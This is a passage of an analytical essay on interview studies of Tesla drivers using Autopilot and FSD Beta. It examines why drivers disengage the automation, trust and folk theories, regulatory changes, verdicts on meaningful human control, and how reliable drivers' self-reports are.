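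Comparing how drivers supervise automation on different roads mixes up the system's reliability with the type of road. City streets have junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so they demand more attention even from someone driving manually. Older research on complacency suggests that people watch reliable automation less closely, and drivers' accounts of how they changed while using the same system are better evidence of this. One told Nordhoff and Hagenzieker that as his confidence in the car grew, he no longer felt he needed his foot close to the brake. Another said his guard came down after he had seen the system operate enough.

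The contrast also depends on what drivers meant by "FSD". Two of the drivers quoted on mind-wandering and sleep called the system "FSD", but the study counts the behaviour only under Autopilot, presumably because the drivers were on highways. Some drivers who thought they were using FSD may therefore have fallen asleep, even though the study gives no count for sleep with FSD Beta.

### Why drivers and cars switch the system off

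Nordhoff found 35 types of reasons for disengaging the automation and grouped them into five categories. Drivers switched the automation off because of their own state, because of something it did or might do, or because of other people. The system switched itself off when its checks on the driver failed. Both drivers and the system switched the automation off when the road or weather was too difficult for it.

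Drivers often took over before the car had made a mistake. One was waiting to turn right when he saw a woman at the crossing and predicted that FSD Beta would drive at her. He said the car started to do so when the light changed. His correct prediction shows that he knew a specific weakness of the system and was watching for it.

When a driver takes over early, it is harder to know whether the car needed correcting. One driver took over during a turn, and his passenger thought the car would have made the turn but that "it looked scary". Taking over was still sensible, since waiting could have caused a crash. But a researcher shouldn't count every such takeover as a crash prevented.

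Some takeovers had little to do with safety. One driver switched FSD Beta off because a woman walking her dog might see it make a terrible turn. Another said his wife had threatened divorce if he used it again with her in the car. But he also described three occasions when it would have caused an accident if he hadn't been paying attention. A count of disengagements would miss interventions that leave the system on, such as tapping the accelerator to get the car through a roundabout.

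Drivers could be just as unsure why the system switched off or issued a warning. Snow on the cameras, a missing lane line or driving too fast could switch it off. One driver lost access to Autopilot after reaching 80 miles an hour while passing a truck, and had to stop and restart the car to get it back. Others got an order to take over immediately on an empty freeway at night, or a warning to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. Drivers can comply with such warnings without learning when to expect the next one.

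Nordhoff's counts are much less useful than these accounts. There are 186 mentions of turning situations, 149 of objects and events, and 138 of anticipated failure. Each mention is a place in the transcripts where a word for the reason occurs near a word for disengaging, so the counts don't measure how many drivers gave each reason. Embarrassment has a count of 2, but Nordhoff accepted a subcategory only if at least five people mentioned it, so the word search must have missed at least three of them.

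In an earlier version of the study, Nordhoff and De Winter organised the reasons for ending automated driving into a "triadic model". In this model, the driver and the automation each assess the other, and either can end the automated driving. Passengers and other road users affect the driver's decision through their discomfort or anger, or through the driver's guess about how they feel. The 2024 version presents the model as a conceptual framework and adds a feedback loop, where switching the system back on influences later judgements about it.

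The model rightly includes other people, since drivers clearly care what they think. Its description of the driver and the automation as "equivalent agents" is less convincing. Either can start a disengagement, but the driver gets the driving task back in both cases and remains responsible throughout. The car also assesses the driver very crudely if it relies on force at the steering wheel. The model organises the reasons for disengagement well, but it doesn't show how often each one leads to a disengagement.

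### Trust and feeling safe

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker asked the same drivers how much they trusted each system. For Autopilot, 93% said they trusted it and nobody expressed distrust. For FSD Beta, 42% expressed trust and 36% distrust. The drivers could therefore distinguish between two products from the same company.

They also knew the basic rules, with 90% saying that Autopilot was a hands-on feature and 79% rejecting the statement that it made driving autonomous. But 75% agreed that Autopilot had no safety issues, which is odd given that drivers are responsible for catching its mistakes.

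Knowing the rules didn't ensure that drivers followed them. If all 103 drivers answered the question about hands, about 10 didn't say that Autopilot was hands-on. But 21 described driving hands-free, so at least 11 of them must have known the rule. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also conclude that correctly understanding the system's abilities and limits did not prevent complacency or misuse.

They explain this with a model called PTS-a. In this model, a driver first judges whether the automation is capable, then predicts whether it can carry out a manoeuvre safely. A favourable prediction produces trust, which makes the driver feel safe. Trust and the feeling of safety both affect how the driver uses the system, and that experience influences the driver's next judgement of what it can do.

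Several drivers described something like a sequence in which they came to trust the car, then felt safe, then looked away from the road. One said he wouldn't look away for a couple of minutes if he didn't trust the car and feel safe. But another felt safe because he could take over at any time, so his feeling of safety came from his own supervision. The sequence is plausible, but a single interview with each driver can't establish that trust comes before feeling safe, because people may impose that order afterwards when they explain their behaviour.

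One driver said that the car made him safer because his reflexes, vision and hearing had declined with age. He may be right about ordinary driving, but the same declines could make it harder for him to notice when the system makes a mistake and take over. The people who feel they need the system most may therefore be among those least able to supervise it. An interviewer should ask such drivers about their last difficult takeover as well as how safe they feel.

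### Drivers' theories of how the car works

To anticipate a mistake, drivers need some idea of what causes it. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers about their "folk theories", informal explanations that people build from experience when they can't see how a system works. Twelve drove Teslas, two drove Polestars, one drove a Chevrolet and one drove a Mitsubishi. All had owned and driven their cars for at least six months.

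Many of their theories concerned what the car could see. One driver thought that too many vehicles and pedestrians overwhelmed it. A Polestar driver who crossed Montana and North Dakota concluded that the system needed other traffic to keep going. Another driver had seen his Tesla avoid a deer but drive through large boxes and potholes. A fourth believed that his car would avoid only things that looked like cones.

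A driver's theory of how the car works can be wrong and still help them. Someone who thinks that crowds overwhelm the car will take over on a busy boardwalk, which is sensible whatever the software is doing. But a driver who sees the car avoid one deer and concludes that it avoids animals might wait too long to take over when it fails to detect the next one. Interviewers should therefore ask what a theory leads the driver to do, as well as whether it is correct.

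Drivers' theories about the system's mistakes were most useful when they included a visible warning sign. At one construction site, the painted lane line ran underneath a concrete barrier. A driver who had grabbed the wheel there now treats a line disappearing under a barrier as a signal to take control. Drivers had far fewer clues about phantom braking. One guessed that the camera had mistaken something for a hole, but admitted that he hadn't worked out what triggered the braking.

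Perry and Ammari also found drivers who switched the system off by accident. One rested his elbow to keep steady pressure on the wheel, but a flinch switched the system off. Another switched it off by lightly touching the brake. In both cases, the car responded to an ordinary reflex as if the driver had decided to take over.

Drivers' settings can also affect control. One woman had read that Tesla blamed a crash on a driver who had chosen the shortest following distance. She used the same setting because, she said, other drivers would cut in if she left a larger gap. A driver in the 2022 interviews found that setting terrifying until he learned how to increase the distance. Interviewers who ask only about hands and eyes would miss these choices, which affect how much time a driver has to respond.

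The four drivers of other makes whom Perry and Ammari interviewed described problems similar to those of Tesla drivers, including trouble when lane lines disappeared. But four people in three makes of car are too few to compare manufacturers, and none of the 16 people interviewed drove a Ford with BlueCruise, which allows hands-free motorway driving. Similar interviews with BlueCruise drivers would be useful, because they take their hands off the wheel with Ford's permission rather than in violation of its rules.

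### What has changed since 2022

Some of the system behaviour that drivers described changed during the Delft study. They told Nordhoff that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had stopped FSD Beta from rolling through stop signs. In December 2023, after the interviews, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers.

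In 2024, Tesla switched to using the cabin camera to check that US drivers using FSD (Supervised) are paying attention, and since then it has allowed them to take their hands off the wheel at any speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which summarises reporting by the car website Electrek. Hands-free driving, which counted as a violation in the 2022 interviews, can now be normal use.

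One of the Delft drivers had written an entire email while driving a Model X, where he knew the camera wasn't watching him, but said he couldn't do that in his Model 3, which had a camera check. His account suggests that a camera can prevent some of the worst distractions. It would do less to help the driver who looked ahead while thinking about something else and later couldn't remember part of the journey.

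Regulators disagree on how much freedom drivers should have. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), the Netherlands provisionally approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, sets out the conditions in its *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check the driver's eyes and whether their hands are available, and persistent inattention leads to a temporary lockout. RDW says the driver remains responsible. It also says the European and US versions are not comparable, so interviewers have to record where a driver used the system.

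RDW has since approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) quotes the authority's 3 November announcement, which also reduced how far drivers could let the system exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. UA.News reports that another Dutch update gives attention warnings earlier and requires drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. In the United States, Tesla has relaxed its reminders, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that whether drivers can text depends on the road situation, although texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states.

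US regulators are still investigating whether the newer software gives drivers a fair chance to intervene. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that NHTSA has upgraded its inquiry into poor-visibility crashes to an engineering analysis, which covers nine crashes and 3.2 million cars. NHTSA found that the system failed to detect poor visibility and didn't alert drivers until just before impact.

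The findings about FSD Beta's constant mistakes, the stress they caused and drivers' low trust in it therefore concern a product that no longer exists. The findings about drivers using weights to fool the steering-wheel check are also out of date, to the extent that the camera has replaced that check. It would be wrong to tell a current owner that FSD makes several mistakes per mile based on what a driver said in 2022.

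The findings about Autopilot may apply better to people using today's FSD than the findings about FSD Beta do. Drivers relaxed when a system had worked well for months, broke rules that they understood, and used the effort they saved for other things. None of this depended on a particular version of the software. If the newer system rarely makes obvious mistakes, its users may supervise it on city streets much as the Delft drivers supervised Autopilot on the highway, but with pedestrians nearby and less time to take over. Researchers can't confirm that from the 2022 interviews and would need to interview experienced owners of the newer system.

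## Reaching a judgement on human control

In their 2025 analysis of the 2022 Tesla interviews, Suryana and colleagues concluded that Autopilot and FSD Beta "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. This is almost certainly true, partly because "fully" sets a demanding standard. To reach a more useful judgement, a researcher has to decide what the counts of coded passages mean and how much failure is too much.

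### From passages to a rating for each feature

For tracking, Suryana and colleagues had given each passage a plus or minus for matching Tesla's description and a second plus or minus for the driver's feeling of safety or trust. They worked out how often each combination occurred for each of the four safety features, then sorted the features into three overlapping classes.

| Class | What puts a feature in it | Features |
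| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent tracking | Many passages with two pluses, few with two minuses | Blind spot monitoring, lane departure avoidance |
| Inconsistent tracking | Similar numbers of both | Emergency braking, collision warning |
| Gap between performance and perceived safety | A "notable proportion" of passages where the feature works but the driver dislikes it | Emergency braking, collision warning, lane departure avoidance |

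More than 80% of the mentions of blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance had two pluses. But the class definitions contain no numbers, so another researcher with the same percentages could sort the features differently. The third class is for features that work but leave the driver distrustful. Blind spot monitoring stayed out of it because only one driver distrusted the feature, and that driver disliked where the warning symbol was rather than how the feature worked. That complaint fits the definition of the third class. Lane departure avoidance was put in the third class, although the only example given also comes from one driver.

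The 80% is a share of what drivers mentioned, so it is a poor measure of how reliable a feature is. Lane keeping works continuously, while emergency braking might act a few times a year. A driver who has had one real emergency stop and one false one will probably mention both. A driver with 50,000 uneventful miles and one dangerous swerve may also give one good report and one bad one, although the two records are very different.

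The ranking itself is more believable because it resembles the 2024 results. In that year's counts by Suryana and colleagues, the car did what the driver wanted in 87% of instances of lane keeping, 59% of lane changing and only 44% of braking. Blind spot monitoring can therefore do well in the 2025 study even if the car is not especially good at changing lanes by itself.

Some of the accounts also conflict. One driver was impressed when the car warned him to take control because a vehicle he hadn't seen was veering into his lane. Another complained that the car detected nothing coming from the side except when driving very slowly. The second driver was stating a belief about the feature, not reporting an event, but the remark still counts as a failure to warn. Only a test of the car could show which driver was right.

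Suryana and colleagues summarise 14 situations that drivers described, giving each one row however many drivers mentioned it. The car met both the driver's and the manufacturer's expectations in five situations, only the manufacturer's in three, and neither's in six. Two of the four features would seem to do well if we counted mentions, but the car passes in only about a third of the situations.

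### Why no driver felt safe during a malfunction

No passage in the 2025 analysis describes a driver who felt safe despite a malfunction. That is suspicious, because the 2024 analysis found 13 roughly similar cases in the same interviews.

The 2025 search would probably have missed the most relevant of these. The program searched for passages about emergency braking by looking for "emergency", "urgent", "disaster", "immediate" or "assistance" near a word such as "braking". The driver who keeps a foot ready to override sudden braking used none of those five words in the published quotation. Neither did the driver who had "never felt unsafe" but brakes manually when the car slows too late for a stop sign.

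The coding may have removed other cases. One driver said that Autopilot took care of 99% of driving, then complained that its phantom braking and false collision warnings were annoying. Suryana and colleagues gave the passage a minus for safety and trust. But a driver can be annoyed with a car without feeling unsafe in it, and the 99% figure suggests trust. If a coder had given the passage a plus, the empty combination would have contained a case.

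### What the tracing counts mean

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues counted how many drivers gave each kind of answer. A driver could be in more than one row.

| Criterion | Kind of answer | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
| | One hand | 13 |
| | Depends on the mode (Autopilot or FSD Beta) | 16 |
| Staying alert | Observes the surroundings | 17 |
| | Attention varies on highways | 7 |
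| | Depends on the mode | 26 |
| Corrective action | Uses the steering wheel | 19 |
| | Uses the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the mode | 28 |
| Responsibility | Accepts control and responsibility | 19 |

The labels make some answers sound more definite than they were. Three quotations illustrate "both hands", but none contains the word "both", and one is just "I do". People who say "hands" may well mean two, but the safest reading is that these 39 drivers said they kept their hands on the wheel.

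Similarly, not all ten drivers under "pedals" kept a foot ready. One mostly kept his feet back from the pedals and moved them closer in heavy traffic or where he trusted the system less. Another rested a foot to the side when using Autopilot. The row includes drivers who talked about pedals when asked whether they were prepared, even some whose answer was roughly "not always". To judge whether drivers are in control, the coder should record what each driver talked about separately from whether the driver was ready.

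"Depends on the mode" is the largest group for both alertness and corrective action, but the label hides a difference between the systems. The published quotations in this group are mostly unfavourable to Autopilot and favourable to FSD Beta. One driver answered the question about hands with "Autopilot no, FSD beta yes". Another was "hyper aware" with FSD Beta but "not so much" with Autopilot. There were exceptions, such as a driver who sometimes took his hands off the wheel with FSD Beta too, though he had learned not to. Splitting the row into one answer for each system would have given much better evidence for the verdict.

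The three rows about hands cover at most 68 of the 99 drivers, and fewer if any driver appears in more than one row, so at least 31 have no coded answer. At least 49 have none for alertness, and at least 42 have none for corrective action. Some may have skipped the question, answered it earlier or given an answer that fewer than five drivers shared.

Data on responsibility are missing for 80 drivers. It would be a serious mistake to report that they refused responsibility, since saying nothing about it is not the same as denying it. It would also be wrong to say that drivers in general accept it. The share who accept could be anywhere from 19%, if all 80 refused, to 100%, if all 80 accepted, and the published count can't narrow that range.

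One driver replied "I strongly disagree" to the statement about not maintaining control, which sounds like an answer on a rating scale. If it was, the team may have answers from nearly every driver, including any who refused, in the original questionnaire data.

### Thirteen one-handed drivers or sixty-three

Suryana and colleagues counted 13 one-handed drivers in 2025, but Nordhoff and colleagues had counted 63 in the same set of interviews. The later study left out four interviews, which can explain at most four of the missing 50.

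Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. The 13 come from question 25, about keeping hands on the wheel "at all times". Nordhoff and colleagues used 11 questions, including the one with pictures of hands on the wheel. A driver who rests one hand at the bottom of the wheel could choose that picture, then truthfully answer "yes" to question 25. This driver could count as one-handed in the 2023 study but fall under "both hands" in the 2025 study.

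The coding explains some of the rest. One driver whom Suryana and colleagues put under "depends on the mode" said, "I'll usually have just one hand", and the published quotation doesn't compare the two systems. But even if all 16 drivers in that row drove one-handed and none was among the 13, the total would be 29, less than half of 63.

Other counts from the two papers support this explanation. The categories in the table are similar but not identical.

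| What drivers described | 2023 | 2025 | Where the answers came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-handed driving | 63 | 13 | Several questions and pictures in 2023, question 25 in 2025 |
| Paying more attention to the surroundings | 47 | 17 | Mainly an open question about experience in 2023, question 26 in 2025 |
| Readiness to take over depends on the system | 31 | 28 | Mainly question 34 in both |

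The counts nearly match where both papers relied on the same question, so it seems unlikely that one team was much stricter than the other.

The 63 is the better figure for how many drivers described driving one-handed. It is a minimum, because others may drive that way without having mentioned it, and it isn't the number who usually do. It also shouldn't be combined with the 39 to divide the sample into careful and careless drivers. If the two groups didn't overlap, they would account for 102 of the 103 drivers. Some drivers are probably in both, because they hold the wheel differently on different roads or answered two questions differently.

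### The argument for the verdict

Suryana and colleagues don't set out their argument in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. A system is fully under meaningful human control only if both tracking and tracing hold.
2. Tracking holds only if the car meets the safety expectations of the driver and the manufacturer in all common situations.
3. Drivers described common situations in which the car did not.
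4. Tracing holds only if drivers consistently stay alert, keep their hands on the wheel, stay ready to correct the car and accept responsibility.
5. Many drivers described doing some of this inconsistently, especially with Autopilot on highways.
6. So the systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control.

The conclusion follows either from steps 1 to 3, without tracing, or from steps 1, 4 and 5, without tracking. Step 1 comes from the philosophical theory, so only steps 2 to 5 need testing.

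The argument depends heavily on step 2, a premise that nobody states. If one common situation is enough for failure, hardly any machine could pass. Even an ordinary car whose brakes fade on long descents would fail. Suryana's thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), is accompanied by propositions for debate. One is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". If that is right, the researchers could have reached their verdict without interviewing anyone. Another proposition treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than an end-state. That is more useful, but researchers would then have to judge how much control there is, where, and whether it is enough.

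Step 3 is the strongest premise. It requires only a few of the accounts to be true, so it holds even if coders drop every doubtful passage. Drivers described phantom braking and a car that would have hit a piece of wood on the highway, and Tesla admits in its manual that obscured lane markings can cause problems. The interviews don't support the stronger claim that the systems "frequently" failed in difficult conditions, because nobody counted how often they succeeded. The verdict also includes rain, snow and faded lane markings, but the results contain no quotations about any of these.

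The judgement can depend on whether the driver counts as part of the system. The car didn't react to the piece of wood, but the driver took over and avoided it, so tracking held if the driver is included and failed if not.

Step 4 is the weakest. Suryana and colleagues write that drivers knew they had to stay alert, "thus formally satisfying the tracing condition", although their behaviour varied. In their verdict, they treat the same variation as a failure of tracing. This requires the further premise that tracing depends on people acting on what they know, which the original theory doesn't obviously include. A driver who hangs a weight on the wheel, understands the danger and accepts the blame is supervising poorly, but is in some ways an easy case for tracing, because responsibility can be traced directly to that decision, leaving no responsibility gap. Suryana makes a related point in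 the thesis summary, that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone".

Step 4 can be repaired if it relies on the driver's capability instead of obedience. A driver who isn't watching usually can't correct the car in time, whatever they know or accept. One-handed driving then hardly matters, but looking at the scenery for long periods matters a great deal. The repaired step still covers only tracing through the driver.

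Step 5 is well supported for Autopilot, though not always by the tracing counts. The verdict cites drivers who put weights on the steering wheel. That evidence comes from the 2023 analysis, and none of the ten kinds of answer is about weights. It is no less true, but the published criteria didn't capture some of the worst behaviour in the interviews.

The two halves of the argument also conflict. One driver trusted the car to stay in its lane and said, "I don't pay as close attention to where I am in the lane". This counts as a success for tracking, but a driver who pays less attention to lane position will be slower to notice when the car drifts. Another driver valued blind spot monitoring because they had no peripheral vision on the right. They also doubted they could drive through Atlanta without Autopilot. Both remarks have two pluses, yet if Autopilot switched itself off in Atlanta,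 this driver would suddenly have to drive without it, which they doubted they could do.

Suryana and colleagues recognise that drivers became less prepared as their confidence grew. But they give one verdict for both systems, and the published tracking percentages combine Autopilot and FSD Beta. A separate verdict for each would have been more informative. FSD Beta in 2022 was worse than Autopilot on its own, but drivers watched it so closely that driver and system together may often have kept the car under better control. Few people would accept that much effort on every drive.

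### One table, four verdicts

The invented table below summarises a researcher's interviews with ten drivers about particular drives. A "yes" in the first three columns means the driver gave specific evidence of watching the road and being ready to act. The last column is about the most dangerous moment each driver described.

| Driver | Autopilot, quiet highway | Autopilot, heavy traffic | FSD Beta, city | Could have prevented a crash at the worst moment |
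| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the car swerved too suddenly |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes | No, the driver was asleep |
| 9 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Here, a driver "usually supervises" if at least two of the first three columns contain a "yes". With this definition, four plausible rules give different verdicts.

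| Rule | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every driver usually supervises | 9 of 10 | Fails |
| Most drivers usually supervise | 9 of 10 | Passes |
| Every driver could have prevented a crash at the worst moment | 8 of 10 | Fails |
| Most drivers supervise, judged separately by mode and road | 4, 9 and 9 of 10 | Fails for Autopilot on quiet highways, passes for the other two |

The system fails the rule about every driver only because of driver 9, and would have passed if driver 9 had declined the interview. It would still have failed the rule about the worst moment, because of drivers 3 and 8. Driver 3 matters most because this person supervised the car properly in all three settings and still couldn't have prevented a crash, a problem that any rule based only on the driver's attention would miss.

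The rule about most drivers obscures the result for quiet highways, where six of the ten drivers weren't supervising. Two of the three columns cover heavy traffic and city streets, so good supervision there outweighs the lack of it on quiet highways. If these people do most of their driving on quiet highways, "usually" is inaccurate.

"Most" is also a low standard for something as dangerous as a car. If the researcher requires 95% of drivers to supervise, all three settings fail. The choice between 50% and 95% depends on how much harm a lapse can do and who bears it, and statistics alone can't settle it. Researchers should therefore set the threshold and explain it before they see the results.

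Researchers also need a rule for unclear answers. If drivers 9 and 10 had only said "I do" when asked whether they paid attention on quiet highways, four drivers would be supervising, four would not, and two would be unclear. Between four and six of the ten could then be supervising, so the interviews wouldn't settle whether the system passes. Researchers can check any count this way, by treating every unclear case first as a "yes" and then as a "no". For the 19 drivers who accepted responsibility, the two counts give opposite verdicts.

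Ten interviews are also too few to support a claim about drivers in general. Even if these ten were a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 12% and 74%. The table can show that supervision lapses on quiet highways, but not that it lapses for most owners.

Suryana and colleagues' verdict is closest to a rule that every driver must supervise in every setting, combined with a similar rule for the car. The systems plainly fail that rule. They also fail the worst-moment rule, since some drivers fell asleep. Too many answers are missing from the published counts to tell whether the systems pass the rule about most drivers. Judging by mode and road fits the interviews best, and suggests that drivers' supervision was weakest when they used Autopilot on highways.

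### Choosing the rule for the purpose

A regulator deciding whether to allow a system should start with the moment when a driver was least in control. Other road users didn't agree to take part, and someone endangered by an inattentive driver isn't helped by the fact that most drivers were paying attention. Interviews can reveal such moments, but the regulator would need other evidence of how often they happen, because no system could pass if a single one were always enough to ban it.

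Designers learn more when each mode and road is judged separately. If a study finds that drivers stop watching on quiet highways, designers can see where to strengthen the attention checks or prevent the system from switching on. They learn almost nothing from an overall pass or fail. Studies of human control should therefore report separate judgements as standard, with the dangerous moments listed beside them.

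Requiring every driver to meet the standard is too strict for attention, since everyone's mind wanders at some point, with or without automation. The requirement makes more sense for basic knowledge, because a manufacturer that relies on its customers to supervise the car can reasonably ensure that they all know they have to. Even one owner who believes the car drives itself is a good reason to change the instructions or the product's name.

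A rule based on most drivers is useful for comparisons, such as whether supervision improved after a software update, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. When comparing, the researcher needs to use the same questions, codes and kind of sample both times, or the result could change as much as the count of one-handed drivers did.

None of the four rules can settle who was to blame for a particular crash. Even if nine out of ten drivers supervise their cars well, the driver in the crash may be the one who does not, or may be someone like driver 3, who did everything right but had no time to act.

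## How far drivers' accounts match what they do

A rule such as "most drivers must supervise" only works if the drivers who say they supervise really do. The Delft researchers interviewed their 103 Tesla drivers but didn't record them on the road, so nobody can check their individual answers. How accurately drivers in general describe their own driving depends on what they are reporting, because they can observe some facts about it and not others. The examples in this table are invented.

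| Subject | Example | How the driver could know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the system | "It doesn't see cones." | It is the driver's own belief, whether or not it is true |
| Hands and feet | "One hand, at the bottom." | By touch, if they paid attention to it |
| Eyes | "I looked away for two seconds." | By remembering the glance, which they mostly won't |
| Mind | "I'm always alert." | Only by catching a lapse |
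| Reaction | "I'd have stopped it in time." | By guessing from past takeovers |
| Reasons | "I looked away because I trusted it." | Partly from memory, partly by guessing |

Kaye, Lewis and Freeman (2018), in *Comparison of self-report and objective measures of driving behaviour and road safety*, searched for studies that measured driving both by asking people and by objective means. Of the 22,728 articles they found, 19 qualified. The two methods gave similar results for some behaviours, such as driving in stressful situations, but different results for sleepiness and vigilance. The difference for vigilance is a problem for research on partial automation, where staying vigilant is most of the driver's job.

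Kaye and colleagues also want more studies that compare "like with like". *Sex differences evident in self-reported but not objective measures of driving*, by Keay, Coxon and colleagues, shows why. They surveyed 343 people aged 75 and over near Sydney and monitored their cars by GPS. Men were 3.85 times more likely than women to say they had driven beyond their local area in the past year, but the GPS data showed no difference between the sexes. Perhaps the men exaggerated or the women forgot some trips. But the answers and the recordings could both be right if the GPS ran for less than a year, because it could have missed trips that people make only every few months.

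### What drivers know

A driver's knowledge is the easiest thing to study in an interview, because the interviewer can test it instead of relying on the driver's word. If a driver says the car will steer round a row of cones, his answer shows what he believes. He might have guessed, or might forget it on the road, but he can't easily pretend to understand something he doesn't.

Drivers' statements about how much they know are far less useful. In an online questionnaire reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021), 89% of 645 drivers agreed with the statement "I always know when my car is in partly automated driving mode" and 5% disagreed. But a driver who wrongly thinks the system is on would also agree, because he thinks he knows which mode the car is in. Interviewers would learn more by asking drivers how they can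 tell that the system is on.

### Hands and feet

Drivers can feel the wheel and the pedals, so what they say about their hands and feet should be among their more accurate statements. The main problem is that people pay little attention to a posture they adopt every day, and when asked, they may describe how they sit when they are thinking about their posture.

The question about hands also has an obvious right answer. Tesla's message to FSD Beta testers gave no instructions about feet, so drivers have less reason to make their answers about feet sound better than the truth. A driver who reports keeping a foot "over the accelerator, because it brakes for nothing" is therefore more believable than one who reports "always both hands" on the wheel.

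How favourably drivers describe their own behaviour may depend on who will see their answers. *The hazards of perception*, a paper on driver education, describes a comparison by Lajunen and Summala that used the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), a widely used survey about bad driving. Applicants to a course for driving instructors filled it in publicly, and students already on the course did so privately. The applicants reported bad behaviour less often, but the bias was fairly small. They also wanted a place on the course, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that motive from the effect of answering publicly.

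The Delft drivers were speaking to an audience, but they were not being selected for anything. Embarrassment may have mattered less than the choice of questions. Two analyses of the same interviews found 13 and 63 one-handed drivers, and they differed mainly in which questions they used. The gap between those counts is much bigger than the one Lajunen and Summala found between public and private answers.

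### Where drivers look, and for how long

Drivers make thousands of glances on a long trip and forget nearly all of them. They remember unusual ones, such as the 15-to-20-second look at an email. Interviews therefore miss most glances of two or three seconds, which are much more common and can also be dangerous, because a car at 70 mph travels about 200 to 300 feet in that time.

Drivers' estimates of duration are even less reliable. The driver who claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up would have been looking away from the road for about 40 minutes at 65 mph. The claim may be true or may have become exaggerated over time, and only a recording could show which.

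Drivers are better at reporting whether they now look away from the road more often. In the 2021 questionnaire, more drivers said they texted, made calls, ate or watched the landscape with partial automation than without it, which fits the month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist by IIHS and MIT. However, Nordhoff and colleagues cite other studies in which drivers reported little difference.

The questionnaire also shows that an overall rating reveals little about drivers' glances. On average, 644 drivers rated the statement "I monitor the performance of my partly automated car most of the time" 4.34 out of 5, with 88% agreeing and 5% disagreeing. Only 1% of respondents said that they rarely monitored the road, and another 1% that they slept. Yet in the 2022 interviews, 46 of the 103 Tesla drivers (45%) described complacency.

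Both results can be accurate, because a driver who answers one email an hour does monitor the car most of the time. The 2021 respondents had also just read an introduction telling them that drivers have to supervise the car and that "your eyes remain on the road". The samples differed too. Only about a third of the respondents drove Teslas, and the researchers had sent the survey link to employees of Toyota Motor Europe as well as to owners' forums. A driver can also mention exceptions in a 78-minute interview but not on a five-point scale.

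The 4.34 figure is therefore poor evidence that drivers watch the road closely enough. The 45% figure is better evidence that lapses happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen or how long they last.

### Whether the mind is on the road

A driver who is lost in thought usually doesn't know it at the time. He notices only when something brings him back, such as a warning or a missed exit, and he can report only the lapses that ended this way. A driver who says his mind never wanders may be right, or he may not notice when it does. More of the Tesla drivers may therefore have experienced mind-wandering or sleep than the 15 who described it.

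Interviewers can partly avoid this problem by asking drivers about stretches of road they can't remember, because people can notice a gap in their memory afterwards. But a gap doesn't prove that the driver was inattentive, since people also forget uneventful drives during which they were watching carefully.

A passenger may have noticed more than the driver. *Is safety in the eye of the beholder?* (Useche, Faus and Alonso, 2022) reviewed 19 articles that compared people's reports of their own behaviour on the road with other people's reports. Most such research suggests that we see our own road behaviour systematically differently from other people's. But a passenger can also be wrong, because she can see which way the driver is facing but not whether he has noticed the brake lights ahead.

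Drivers may misjudge their effort as well as their attention. In the 2022 interviews, 73 drivers said that Autopilot reduced their workload. But Nordhoff and colleagues cite a study by Stapel and colleagues that found that objective workload was higher with Autopilot, particularly in complex traffic. Either supervising the car takes effort that drivers don't notice, or the 73 drivers were mostly thinking of easy highway driving.

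### How fast the driver would react

A driver who says "I would have caught it" is making a prediction, so he can't check it against memory. At best he can reason from earlier takeovers, and he probably recalls the ones that went well more easily if he still drives the car and is happy with it.

People also seem to be poor judges of how their own driving changes. De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015) point out in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* that new drivers' accident risk drops dramatically in their first few years, while the errors they report stay roughly constant. They suggest that drivers have trouble remembering their errors, or that they compare themselves with equally experienced drivers. A Tesla owner who says he reacts as fast as ever after two years of using Autopilot could be making the opposite mistake and missing a decline in his skill.

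Coders should record statements like these as signs of confidence rather than capability. The simulator study of phantom braking is much better evidence of what drivers can do, although its results may not fully apply to real roads.

### Why the driver did it

People can remember an event accurately and still be wrong about why they acted as they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that we often have no direct access to the mental processes behind our behaviour. When asked for a reason, we may offer a plausible theory of why a person would act that way. In one demonstration, people compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but they didn't mention position when they explained their choice.

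The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can usually say accurately what they are attending to, or what they attended to a moment ago. Their reports become unreliable when a question asks about something they never attended to, or for a general explanation of their behaviour.

"I saw the woman at the crossing and thought the car would go for her" is good evidence if the driver says it soon afterwards, because he is reporting what passed through his mind. "I look away more because I trust the car" is much weaker evidence. The driver may have noticed his trust and his looking away, and inferred that one causes the other. He could be right, but someone who had only read about Autopilot could give the same explanation. It therefore helps to ask what the driver saw and thought before asking why he acted.

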